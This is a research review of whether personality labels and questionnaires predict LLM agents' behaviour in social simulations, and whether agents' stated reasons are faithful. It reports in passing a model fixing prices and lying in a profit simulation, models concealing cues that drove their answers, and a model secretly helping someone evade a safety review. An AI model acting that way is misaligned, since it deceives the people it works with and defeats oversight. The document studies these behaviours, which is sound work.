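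Han and colleagues' last experiment avoids this problem because it changed the scores deliberately. They used three styles of prompt to create an agreeable persona from trait words, then tested whether the questionnaire and the sycophancy task could each identify the runs with the persona. In the result they highlight, an increase of one standard deviation in reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by e^3.95, or about 50. For sycophancy the figure was e^0.03, or 1.03, which is no better than guessing. One of the sycophancy estimates was significant, but even the largest was only about 1.4. A persona built around self-regulation likewise changed the questionnaire answers but had no significant effect on risk-taking. It also raised reported conscientiousness more than it raised reported self-regulation, and lowered reported agreeableness, although the prompt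 hadn't asked for either change.

This seems to contradict Sakai and colleagues, whose agreeableness prompts took GPT-4o and GPT-5 from frequent cooperation to none. The most likely explanation is the wording, because their sentence for low agreeableness more or less specified the move to make in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A list of agreeable traits doesn't indicate whether a model should change its mind about a moral dilemma, but a questionnaire item is often a close paraphrase of the trait words in the prompt. If this is right, the questionnaire is the task that matches the persona best, and a high score on it is weak evidence of how the model will behave on tasks that match less well.

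Researchers at Cambridge reached a more favourable conclusion. According to Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*, they gave various models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 questions, and compared the scores with behaviour in other tasks. The scores of larger, instruction-tuned models were reliable and predicted behaviour, and traits set by the prompt carried over into the models' social media posts. But writing a post in character is much like answering the questionnaire, because in both the model puts a personality into words. Gregory Serapio-García, one of the lead researchers, similarly warns in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and still behave aggressively in a real task with the same prompt.

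Model size may also matter. In Han and colleagues' results, the small Llama and Qwen models matched the human direction 43 to 50 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for Qwen3-235B. Only Qwen3-235B was clearly better than chance. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier and none was a reasoning model, so today's models could well do better.

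Even so, a general questionnaire leaves out the goals that an agent's instructions give it. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximize the profit of a business. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied to get better terms. This conduct is hard to reconcile with the conscientious, agreeable profile that chat models usually report, but they report that profile when answering questions with no profit at stake.

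### Agents compared with their own survey answers

In Han and colleagues' tasks, a single model answers alone. Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, ran a similar check on conversations, which are closer to the club fair. They gave each agent an age, gender, education level and US home region. Each agent first answered a survey alone. Some questions measured its preference on a topic, such as taxes or Coca-Cola against Pepsi, from 1 to 5. Nine others measured how easily it could be persuaded, which Mooney and colleagues call openness, though it is narrower than the Big Five trait. The agents then discussed the topic in pairs, and a model judge rated their final agreement, also from 1 to 5.

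Mooney and colleagues took six predictions from theories of human behaviour and tested them on nine open-weight models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters.

| Prediction | Models that passed |
|---|---|
| Partners with closer preferences agree more | 5 of 9 |
| More open partners agree more | 7 of 9 |
| Taking a firm stance raises agreement between like-minded partners and lowers it between opposed ones | 1 of 9 |
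| A shared dislike unites partners as much as a shared liking | 0 of 9 |
| The topic makes no difference when preferences are identical | 0 of 9 |
| Opposed partners who are hard to persuade agree least | 1 of 9 |

In the largest Gemma model, average agreement fell from 3.76 between partners with the same preference to 1.90 between partners at opposite ends of the scale, as expected. But among opposed partners, those who had described themselves as hardest to persuade agreed the most. Telling both partners to take a firm stance raised their agreement by 0.20, even when they disagreed completely. Agreement averaged 4.8 between two agents that both strongly liked something, but only 2.6 between two that both strongly disliked it.

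Mooney and colleagues conclude that the agents look coherent on the surface and fall apart under closer inspection. The agents' survey answers do seem to be a poor guide to the details of their conversations, but the table exaggerates the contrast between the easy tests and the hard ones. To pass either of the two easy tests, a model needed only a significant correlation in the right direction. To pass the last one, the least persuadable pairs had to agree significantly less than every other combination, after a correction for multiple comparisons. The test on topics works the other way round, since a model passes only if no difference turns up, and with enough conversations almost any difference will. (The differences in Gemma reached 0.71 points, though, so they weren't trivial.)

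The result on shared dislikes may also have other explanations. Two people who both reject the statement that taxes help society may do so for opposite reasons and still disagree. The judge may also have rated gloomy conversations as disagreements. Mooney and colleagues calibrated it with five rated sample conversations, but that may not be enough to rule out this error.

No people went through the same procedure, so we don't know how many of the six tests a group of human volunteers would pass. The standard the agents failed comes from theories, each based on its own experiments.

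### People's answers and single acts

Defenders of personality tests for models can point out that human self-reports also predict conduct poorly. Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about how weakly a questionnaire score predicts any single act, and a common rule of thumb puts the upper end of the correlation at about 0.3.

The usual answer in psychology is to average over many acts. If a trait correlates with each single act at r, and the acts correlate with one another at ρ, then its correlation with the average of n acts is

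r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If a trait score correlates with each act at r = 0.3, and the acts correlate with each other at ρ = 0.15 (invented but plausible values), the score correlates at 0.68 with the average of twenty acts. A trait can therefore predict how someone behaves over a year well, even if it predicts what they do on a given evening poorly.

This reply is a fair objection to dismissing or crediting a label because of a single episode, such as Agent 34's refusal at the club fair. But it doesn't defend the questionnaires in these two studies, because both studies had already averaged their results. Han and colleagues collected 27 outputs for each condition, and Mooney and colleagues compared whole groups of pairs. Averaging strengthens a weak link that points in the right direction, but it can't help much when the direction is right only about half the time.

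The gap between answers and conduct also has a different source in models than in people. People who say they enjoy parties are partly reporting what they remember of parties. Their reports may be vain or mistaken, but they draw on years of self-observation, and the same person fills in the form and goes to the party. A model given no personality label has no such record. It produces the answer that best continues the prompt, and its training has made agreeable answers likely. With a label, the answer mostly follows from the label. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, point out that these questionnaires were designed and validated for people, and that it remains unclear whether they apply to models.

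Psychologists rely on questionnaires largely because they can't put the same person in the same situation a hundred times. Experimenters can do this with an agent, so they have little reason to give it a questionnaire.

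## Social simulations re-run under stricter conditions

If a model's prompt contains the word "introvert" and then an invitation to a party, the model can easily infer what the experimenter expects, and repeating the simulation doesn't fix this. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, looked for this and similar problems in published simulations. They proposed six conditions that a simulation should meet before anyone uses it to draw conclusions about human society, and re-ran five experiments with those conditions enforced. Their first version covered about 40 papers, and a much larger version followed in September 2026.

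### The six conditions

PIMMUR is made up of the conditions' initials.

- Profile: the agents differ in some way that could affect their behaviour, such as age, job, values or personality.
- Interaction: the agents respond to what other agents say or do, and not to a summary written by the experimenter, such as "ten of your peers chose A".
- Memory: the agents keep information from one round to the next.
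- Minimal-Control: the instructions explain how to take part but don't push the agents towards a particular result.
- Unawareness: the agents can't tell which experiment they are in or what result the researchers expect.
- Realism: the researchers compare the outcome with data about people, and not only with a mathematical theory.

Giving each agent a Myers-Briggs type in its instructions satisfies the Profile requirement, but it may violate Minimal-Control and Unawareness, depending on what the experiment measures.

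### How published simulations scored

For the 2026 version, Zhou and colleagues found 350 papers describing 576 simulations. To test Unawareness, they gave each simulation's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked them to identify the experiment and its expected result. A simulation failed if at least three models answered correctly. The same models also looked for instructions that could steer the agents towards the result, and a simulation failed this second test if at least three models found any.

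On average, the models recognised the experiment 65.2 percent of the time. The rate was 84 percent for studies of conformity, 25 percent for open-ended agent societies and 8 percent for crowd movement. The crowd figure seems to come from only four simulations, since every model's score is a multiple of 25 percent, but it suggests that models are less likely to recognise a scene like the club fair than a classic psychology experiment.

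The recognition rate measures how many simulations recognition could have affected, because a model that can name an experiment when asked may not use that knowledge when it acts. The six models are also newer than those used in many of the simulations.

The models flagged 50.6 percent of the instructions as steering. This figure is less reliable because the models differed widely, with GPT-5.6 flagging 72 percent and Gemini 3.7 Flash 27 percent. On a sample of 33 simulations, the models' chance-corrected agreement with human reviewers ranged from 0.24 to 0.61.

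### Friends, enemies and a well-known theory

One re-run concerned balance theory, which the psychologist Fritz Heider proposed in 1946. Under this theory, relationships among three people are stable, or "balanced", if all three are friends or if two friends share an enemy. A later extension also counts three mutual enemies as balanced. Cisneros-Velarde (2024) had reported that language-model agents can reach balance.

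In the original set-up, each agent read a list of who liked whom and then chose whether its new opinion of another agent would be positive or negative. Every recent model that Zhou and colleagues tested identified the theory from these instructions, and agents often cited Heider in their reasoning.

For the re-run, Zhou and colleagues gave each agent a name and a set of Big Five traits. The agents talked as a group and had to work out from the conversation who liked whom. They then described their feelings in their own words, and a program scored each description as positive or negative. Each of the three agents started with a positive or negative opinion of the other two, which makes six opinions in total and 2⁶ = 64 possible starting points. The researchers ran each starting point ten times on Llama 3 70B.

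Balanced outcomes fell from 60.7 to 34.4 percent under the stricter conditions. Zhou and colleagues added the conditions one at a time. Letting the agents talk changed almost nothing, giving them distinct profiles lowered the rate by 14 points, and hiding the purpose brought the total drop to 26 points. In the re-run, an agent with two friends who disliked each other typically remarked on the tension and stayed friends with both.

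Zhou and colleagues conclude that the balance "vanishes", which is too strong. If two agents count as friends or enemies only when their feelings match, 5 of the 64 starting points (8 percent) are balanced, so the re-run's 34.4 percent is still far more than the agents started with. The re-run also changed the scoring. An agent that describes an enemy politely might now count as liking them, which would reduce balance even if its attitude were the same. The paper's first version put the re-run figure at 10.9 percent, so the size of the drop evidently depends on how the re-run is done.

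### The other four re-runs

| Experiment | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Share of agents believing the news fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
| Passing a message along a chain | Removed an instruction to be as accurate as possible | Messages drifted from the original faster |
| Following the herd | Agents discussed a question instead of reading a count of others' answers | Agents switched to the group's answer less often |
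| Growth of a friendship network | Agents chatted with others instead of seeing how many friends each had | A few agents still gathered most of the links |

The fake-news experiment is the clearest case of an instruction producing the result. Its prompt told agents that people often favour information that fits their beliefs, and instructed the agents to do the same. Agents repeated this instruction in their reasoning and endorsed the false story. Without the instruction, they more often asked for independent verification. Zhou and colleagues also reworded the prompts to check whether any change in wording would have the same effect, and a 16-point gap remained. The test used only six news stories and an old model, GPT-3.5.

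Four of the five findings weakened and one held. Zhou and colleagues picked these experiments because each broke Minimal-Control or Unawareness and had public code, so we can't infer how many findings from the 576 simulations would also weaken.

### What a personality label gives away

Zhou and colleagues don't treat an assigned trait as steering. Their human reviewers accepted Big Five traits as a way to vary a population, although the six models often flagged them. The researchers also exempt studies that deliberately program a human characteristic into the agents.

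This is reasonable when personality is part of the background, as in the fake-news re-run, but less helpful when the researcher wants to know what personality does. Under Zhou and colleagues' rule, an instruction breaks Minimal-Control if the simulation would still run without it but the result would probably disappear. Any personality label that has an effect would therefore break Minimal-Control. For labels, a better question is how closely the wording matches the behaviour being measured.

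The personality prompts differ in how closely their wording matches the behaviour being measured. The label "ISTJ" doesn't mention invitations. "Introvert" is closer, and "reserved, quiet, and reflective", from an introvert prompt in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, is closer still. The closest matches were the type descriptions in some of the two-player games and the direct orders in the Moltbook personality files. The most consistent persona in *The Story Shapes the Agent* also had a description that matched its task, since it "prefers learning through conversation" and talking was one of the games' actions.

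Unawareness is even harder to satisfy. Psychologists usually keep the purpose of an experiment from participants, because people who guess it may act accordingly. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) points out that models may also recognise a test and adapt to it. A person who takes a personality questionnaire a month before a party has little reason to connect the two, but an agent gets its personality label and the party invitation in the same prompt.

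Experimenters can check whether agents are acting on a guess about what the study expects. Zhou and colleagues recommend asking the model beforehand what the experiment is about. If it answers that introverts are expected to decline invitations, the experimenter can replace the label with a life history that never mentions sociability. A second check is to tell some of the agents that the study expects introverts to accept more invitations than extraverts. If the introverts among them then accept more, they are following the stated expectation.

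### Stereotype, hint or human behaviour

If a careful swap test finds that agents labelled as introverts decline more invitations, the model may be following a hint in the instructions, reproducing a stereotype of introverts, or reproducing how introverts really behave. These explanations can overlap, but they predict different results.

| Test | Obeying a hint | Playing a stereotype | Reproducing human behaviour |
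|---|---|---|---|
| Remove wording that names the behaviour | Effect disappears | Effect remains | Effect remains |
| State the opposite expectation | Effect reverses | Effect mostly remains | Effect mostly remains |
| Compare with people's guesses about introverts | No particular match | Close match | Match only where the guesses are right |
| Compare with introverts in the same situation | No particular match | Direction may match, but size is often wrong | Direction, size and variety match |

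The first two tests need only agents, but the last two need people. Suppose, with invented figures, that introverts decline 45 percent of invitations and extraverts 35 percent. Other people guess 75 and 20 percent, and the agents decline 80 and 15 percent. The agents have the direction right, but they are reproducing the stereotype, because their gap of 65 points is close to the guessed gap of 55 and far from the real gap of 10. Detecting a real gap of 10 points with 80 percent probability would take about 370 introverts and 370 extraverts, each making one decision.

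A stereotype can be accurate. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, give the example of chief executives. About 90 percent of those at Fortune 500 companies are men, so a simulation in which half are women would be less realistic. Similarly, it may be realistic for simulated introverts to decline somewhat more often, but not for every one of them to decline. Anthis and colleagues also cite evidence that Big Five traits are much more strongly correlated in models than in people. An agent labelled as an introvert may therefore become more anxious or less agreeable than a typical introvert, and either change could make it decline.

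The direction of an effect is the easiest part to match. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) altered models' internal activity to induce Big Five traits and compared the effects on benchmark scores with predictions from psychology. The direction matched in 14 of 19 comparisons, better than the 52 percent that Han and colleagues found when they compared questionnaire answers with behaviour. But all 14 matches came from openness and conscientiousness, which each matched in 7 of 8 comparisons (87.5 percent). Extraversion, the trait most relevant to an invitation, had no matches.

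*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) offers a more demanding method, which is to take findings about people that later human studies support and run the original statistical tests on agents' responses. The agents may reproduce a finding, miss it, reverse it or get its size wrong. Researchers could use the same method with established findings about extraverts.

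### Agents and people in the same task

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task that 764 people had already completed. Players choose one of nine numbered locations, and higher numbers bring more points but a greater risk of a predator attack. They play first alone and then in pairs, where the pair's location is the midpoint of the two choices. The agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, with descriptions that made them risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking.

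Playing alone, the three kinds of agent chose average locations of 3.1, 4.5 and 7.2. Agents with no description averaged 4.3, and people averaged 4.9. The descriptions stated the agent's attitude to risk and whether the agent intended to seek or avoid it, so these differences could come from agents following the hint in their descriptions.

When paired, the agents moved towards each other's preferences, as people do. But among people the bolder partner moved further (0.54 locations, compared with 0.34 for the cautious partner), while among agents the cautious partner moved further (0.67, compared with 0.36 for the bolder partner). People also adjusted to their partner's last move, but the agents showed no detectable sign of doing so. Checking only whether pairs converged would have missed these differences.

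Okada and colleagues compared their agents, half of which were risk-seekers, with the whole human sample, so the study can't show whether a risk-averse agent behaves like a risk-averse person. To test personality labels, the researchers would also need each participant's trait scores, so that they could compare agents and people with similar scores.

Even then, a label may contain too little information. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) simulated individual participants in debates and compared how the agents' and the participants' opinions changed. The agents differed significantly from the participants unless they started with realistic opinions on the topic, which a four-letter type doesn't provide.

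### Why looking believable isn't enough

Few simulation builders make comparisons like these. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 simulations that used language models to represent people. In 22, the only main method of validation was subjective, meaning that someone judged the behaviour believable or thought it resembled a known social pattern. The judges included the researchers themselves, paid online workers and other language models. Fifteen of the 22 used no other method of validation. Most of the 35 studies relied on a single run.

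Larooij and Törnberg argue that a simulation needs to be accurate in the respects that matter for its purpose. To test a social media algorithm, for example, researchers need simulated users who react to posts as real users do, and it matters much less whether the posts read like real ones. They say that researchers who give agents personalities would often need to compare each agent with the person it represents.

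Believability is an especially poor test of personality labels because the judges know the stereotypes too, so they may favour a stereotyped agent over an accurate one. For example, an ISTJ who accepts an invitation might seem out of character to someone who has read about ISTJs, even if most real ISTJs would accept. The model judges that guessed types from dialogue in Krabbe and Shi's study have the same weakness, since an agent can be easy to recognise because it is a caricature.

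Meeting the PIMMUR conditions doesn't show that a simulation is valid either. The first version of Zhou and colleagues' paper lists *Generative Agents*, the simulated town with the Valentine's Day party, as one of only four papers that met all six conditions. But Larooij and Törnberg class that study's validation as subjective.

### The case for using simulations anyway

Anthis and colleagues accept most of these problems but think researchers can solve them. They argue that simulations are already useful for pilot studies and exploration, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false one. A simulated club fair might suggest that introversion matters mainly when someone has no other plans. Researchers could cheaply test that idea on a few hundred agents before recruiting any people, and a wrong answer would do little harm if a human study followed.

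Their strongest evidence comes from 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 predicted the experiments' effects with a score of 91 percent on an adjusted measure of correlation, compared with 84 percent for laypeople. But it forecast the results without playing the participants, and it was much less accurate about particular groups than about the whole population, so it may also be less accurate about introverts. Anthis and colleagues recommend this forecasting approach partly because it may reduce models' tendency to please the user. An experimenter could ask a model what share of introverts would accept an invitation, and compare the answer with the share of the model's introverted agents that accept.

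They also recommend giving agents much richer information about real people. In one study they cite, researchers interviewed 1,052 people and put each transcript into an agent's prompt. The agents predicted the participants' survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

Later studies disagree about whether more detailed profiles help. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) found that agents' personality scores came closer to human norms as their profiles became more detailed and realistic. But Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that adding attributes such as education and decision style made agents more alike. In their marketing tests, profiles with only age and gender predicted people's behaviour with 61.8 percent accuracy, against 50.7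 percent for detailed customer profiles written by experts. The source of the detail may explain the difference. An interview records how one person's traits, history and opinions fit together, while a list of attributes leaves the model to fill in the connections, perhaps with stereotypes. This is only a guess, because the studies also measured different things.

How much checking a simulation needs depends on the claim it is used to support. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that even an exploratory result should hold for more than one prompt, random seed and model. For example, the persona rewording that sharply changed GPT-5.2's cooperation changed another model's by only 1 percentage point. A claim about why something happened needs further checks, including on the agents' memory and interaction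 rules. Liu and colleagues make such a claim when they say that personality strongly influenced the refusal at the club fair.

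## Whether an agent's stated reasons show what caused its choice

Liu and colleagues' main evidence for that claim was a model-generated paragraph describing agent 34 as a goal-oriented ISTJ. Simulations produce a lot of text like this. What it can show depends on which part of the program generated it and when, but researchers tend to call all of it the agent's reasoning.

### Four kinds of text

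- A plan for a scene, such as the club-fair text that covered both friends. It shows what behaviour the model associates with a type, but not how one agent reached a decision.
- A justification in character. An agent writes that it prefers quiet evenings and then declines a party. The sentence belongs to the character, like a line in a play. But the model has the sentence in its input when it generates the action, so the sentence may also influence what the agent does.
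- A reasoning trace. Many recent models generate a long working text before they answer, which other agents usually don't see. The trace can step outside the character, for example by noting that the instructions ask for an ISTJ.
- An explanation after the event. The experimenter asks the agent why it acted as it did. The answer can't have influenced the choice, because the model generated it later, using whatever earlier text the program still supplied.

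In *Learning dynamics from online-offline systems of LLM agents* (2026), agents with Big Five profiles decided whether to share a news story with their neighbours, and the researchers asked them why after the simulation. But the original instructions had told the agents to decide based on their personality, so an explanation that mentions personality may only be repeating the instructions.

### Plausible and faithful reasons

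A stated reason is plausible if it makes sense to someone who knows the character and the situation, and faithful if it names what changed the choice. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses a common definition, under which an explanation is faithful if it matches the model's true reasoning process. Nobody can observe that process directly, so experimenters test what the explanation implies. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, counts reasoning as faithful if changing the factors the model called decisive changes its behaviour as expected. For example, if agent 34 declined because it is an ISTJ, it should decline less often when given a different personality label.

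People also give plausible reasons that don't reflect how they decided. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites work by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who found this when they asked people why they preferred one item to another.

A language model can also take plausible reasons from its prompt. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, had 94 women in India rate three sunscreen concepts and explain their ratings. The women's reasons helped predict how much they wanted to buy each product, even after accounting for their backgrounds and the product's features. Models then generated reasons for the same women. These often sounded right, but many repeated selling points from the product description instead of identifying what the woman had liked or disliked. A model explaining an agent's choice can just as easily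 repeat the personality type named in the agent's profile.

### Planting a cause and looking for it in the explanation

The standard test of faithfulness uses a cue planted in the prompt. Turpin and colleagues introduced it in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct answer was always (A). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), this pattern influenced the models' answers to new questions, but their step-by-step explanations did not mention it and argued for the favoured answer as if the models had reached it on its merits.

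This is a swap test with a cue in place of a label. If adding the cue changes the model's answer to the one the cue favours, the cue probably caused the change, and an explanation that doesn't mention the cue leaves out a cause.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models with six kinds of cue, including an expert's opinion and an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which some models wrote that they saw no hints in a question while demonstrably using one.

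Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of cue. The rate at which models acknowledged the cues ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It depended little on model size but heavily on the type of cue.

| Cue | Answers that changed | Reasoning acknowledged the cue |
|---|---|---|
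| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Some of these changes probably had nothing to do with the cue, because almost any added text can change a close decision. Young's sixth cue, which only moved the favoured answer to position (A), gives a rough estimate of how many, since it changed 186 of 5,976 answers. If 186 of the changes under every other cue were also unrelated to the cue, and the models rightly didn't mention it in those cases, acknowledgement would rise from 35.5 to about 50 percent for the earlier-answer cue and from 79.4 to about 84 percent for the unauthorised one. The difference between the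 cues would shrink but not disappear.

The cue that models acknowledged least often was a claim about their own past. That cue is also the most like an agent's memory, so an agent that declines an invitation partly because its memory contains many earlier refusals may not mention them as a reason.

How often models disclose cues depends heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 percent in Chen and colleagues' study and 74.8 percent in Young's. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found 59 percent, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young's cues were more explicit than Chen and colleagues', and Young's model judge may have been more lenient. Reasoning models seem to disclose cues more often than older models, but no single percentage describes how honest a model's explanations are.

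Young also searched for keywords related to the cue. They appeared in about 87.5 percent of reasoning traces but only 28.6 percent of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young concludes that models recognise the cue's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers to multiple-choice questions are often too short to include such details. Either way, an agent's reasoning trace is more likely than its spoken line to show what caused its choice.

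### Incomplete explanations and natural causes

Leaving out a cause doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. Zaman and Srivastava argue that any short explanation has to omit some influences, and that many explanations that fail this test are therefore incomplete rather than unfaithful. For example, an appointment and a reserved temperament could both influence Agent 34's choice, even if it mentions only the appointment.

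To support this, they generated many explanations for each question. With 16 tries, Google's small Gemma 3 model mentioned the professor's opinion at least once in close to 90 percent of cases. If every try has the same chance of mentioning the cue, a chance of only 13 percent is enough to produce this result, because 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. Someone who reads a single explanation would then usually find no mention of the cue. For cues in metadata or in marks beside the answers, extra tries hardly helped the small models mention them.

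Planted cues are also artificial, but unfaithful explanations appear without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found such explanations on standard benchmark questions. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues started from odd behaviour in ordinary tasks and edited the prompt to look for its causes. In one case, a larger Gemma 3 model misstated the range of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. The code's two parameters were misleadingly named "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

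Another of their cases involves an instruction that resembles a personality label. A model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review, and the experiments traced this to a line in its instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". Few people would guess that those adjectives had this effect. An explanation based on what a bold character is like might also miss it, because secretly evading a review isn't honest.

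### Why a personality label is a hard case

These experiments mostly test whether an agent's explanation omits something that caused its choice. An agent given a personality label is at least as likely to make the opposite error, citing the label as the reason for a choice it would have made without it.

The prompt contains the personality label, often with an instruction to act on it, and the model has learned the traits associated with the type. When an agent declines an invitation, the model can write "as an ISTJ, I prefer to keep my commitments" whether the agent declined because of the label, because it was already going somewhere else, or because the model declines most such invitations. If the agent had accepted, the model could have used the label to explain that too, by writing that ISTJs are loyal to their friends.

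How much we learn from such an explanation depends on how often the agent gives it when the label made no difference. In the invented swap test for agent 34, the ISTJ label accounted for 20 of 180 refusals, or 11 percent. Suppose the agent cites its type in 90 percent of those 20 refusals and in 85 percent of the other 160. It then cites its type 154 times (18 + 136) and is right 18 times, or 12 percent. That is barely above 11 percent, so we learn almost nothing from the explanation. If the agent cited its type in only 10 percent of the other refusals, it would be right 18 times out of 34, or 53 percent.

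Experimenters can't observe which individual refusals depended on the personality label, but they can compare how often agents cite it in different situations. Suppose the label has a large effect on refusals when an agent has no plans and a small one when it does. If the explanations are informative, agents should cite the label more often when they have no plans. If agents cite it equally often in both situations, their explanations are weak evidence of the label's effect.

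*ANIMASK* comes closest to testing at scale whether agents' stated reasons show what caused their choices. It reports interviews with characters in simulated stories about their knowledge, relationships and traits. The answers matched the assigned personas well, with average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100. Yet when decisions were compared with and without the persona, the persona changed the outcome in fewer than one in five of 3,846 cases. Characters that described their personas more accurately did not make choices that depended more on those personas.

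The interview questions were about who the characters were, not why they had made a particular choice, so they weren't a direct test of stated reasons. The study also compared actions only by how forceful they were, on a five-step scale from giving way to crossing a line by force or deception, so a persona that changed whom a character helped but not how forcefully it acted would count as having no effect. An agent's fluent account of its own personality is still clearly weak evidence that the personality drove a decision, and so is a recognisable writing style. When Roytburg and Ippolito limited their classifier to one Gemma model's posts, it picked the right persona about half the time, 22 times the chance rate, but this shows only that the persona affected the writing.

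Researchers can also conclude too quickly that a persona had no effect. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play poker and told one player at each table to be "tight-aggressive", that is, to fold marginal hands and bet heavily on strong ones. Wang compared every move with a simple rule based on the odds. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the player with the persona followed the rule 55.5 percent of the time, and a player without one followed it 53.1 percent of the time. Wang takes this as a hint that the persona barely changed behaviour.

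But whether an agent follows the rule doesn't measure its playing style. Wang's results also list how many decisions each player made over 200 hands. When both players ran on Haiku, the one with the persona made 23 percent fewer decisions than the one without. The difference was 31 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 37 percent on DeepSeek-Reasoner. A player who folds early has fewer decisions left to make, so the persona probably did make the agents play tighter. If an agent had said it folded because it was a tight player, it might well have been right.

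### Reasons that belong to the performance

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a character, which makes it possible to discuss in-character reasons without treating the model as a person. The model continues the text as that character plausibly would, so the character can have beliefs and motives within the performance that the model itself need not have.

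On this account, "I'm too reserved for the music club" is a line the model writes for a character, agent 34. The line can describe the character well without showing what caused the model's choice. Similarly, a novelist can tell readers that a character stayed at home out of shyness, when the novelist may have kept the character there because the plot required it, and nothing in the character's thoughts would reveal that.

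Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the idea with the game of 20 questions. A person answering the questions chooses an object before the first one, but a chatbot in that role doesn't commit to an object and instead gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the answers equally well.

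Agent 34's excuse, a promise to meet someone at the caving club, can be tested the same way. The experimenter would save the conversation just before the excuse and generate the next line 100 times. If agent 34 mentions an appointment in some runs, tiredness in others and a dislike of music in the rest, it was probably making up an excuse each time. Shanahan and colleagues similarly suggest that widely varying answers are a sign that the model is making them up. Consistent answers wouldn't show that the stated reason caused the choice, because a model that knows the stereotype might call every ISTJ reserved in all 100 runs, whether or not the label affected the choice.

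Their paper is about base models, and they say it's unclear how far the account holds after further training. Most of the agents in these simulations run on models that have had further training, so some of the agents' stated reasons could come from the default Assistant that Marks and colleagues describe.

### Reasons that shape the choice

A language model generates each word from all the text before it, so a stated reason can affect the choice that follows even if it is only part of playing the assigned personality. For example, a sentence about being reserved can make a refusal more likely.

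Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested this by inserting sentences into models' reasoning traces. They used 50 requests whose answers predictably include a certain item. For example, models asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century almost always included Einstein. They began the trace with a sentence about avoiding Einstein, giving either a mild reason (pseudoscientific groups had misused the name) or a hostile one (the model hated humans). They then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein.

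| Model | Item still in the answer, mild / hostile reason | Model disclosed the inserted reason, mild / hostile |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% / 26.4% | 35.3% / 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% / 8.1% | 70.9% / 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% / 7.8% | 14.2% / 1.0% |

Without the inserted text, all three models included the expected item more than 99 percent of the time, so the traces clearly affected the answers. But each inserted sentence contained a decision ("I should avoid Einstein") as well as a reason. In the larger Qwen model, a mild reason and an absurd one had almost the same effect, which suggests that most of the effect came from the decision.

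What the models wrote before choosing was a much better guide to the cause of their choice than their answers to follow-up questions. In those answers, they often gave respectable reasons that had nothing to do with the inserted text, such as wanting a diversity of scientific fields. Hao and colleagues describe this as concealment, and report that internal activity linked to sycophancy and deception was strong during these answers. The models may also have been producing what a sensible assistant would say, particularly when the true answer was that the trace expressed hatred of humans.

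When Wang's poker players stated a decision on a separate line, they did something else only 0.7 to 1.8 percent of the time. An earlier method, which searched their prose for phrases such as "should raise", had put the mismatch at 22 to 26 percent, mainly because players mention moves they go on to reject. Anyone judging from a conversation whether an agent accepted an invitation could also mistake an option it mentioned for its decision.

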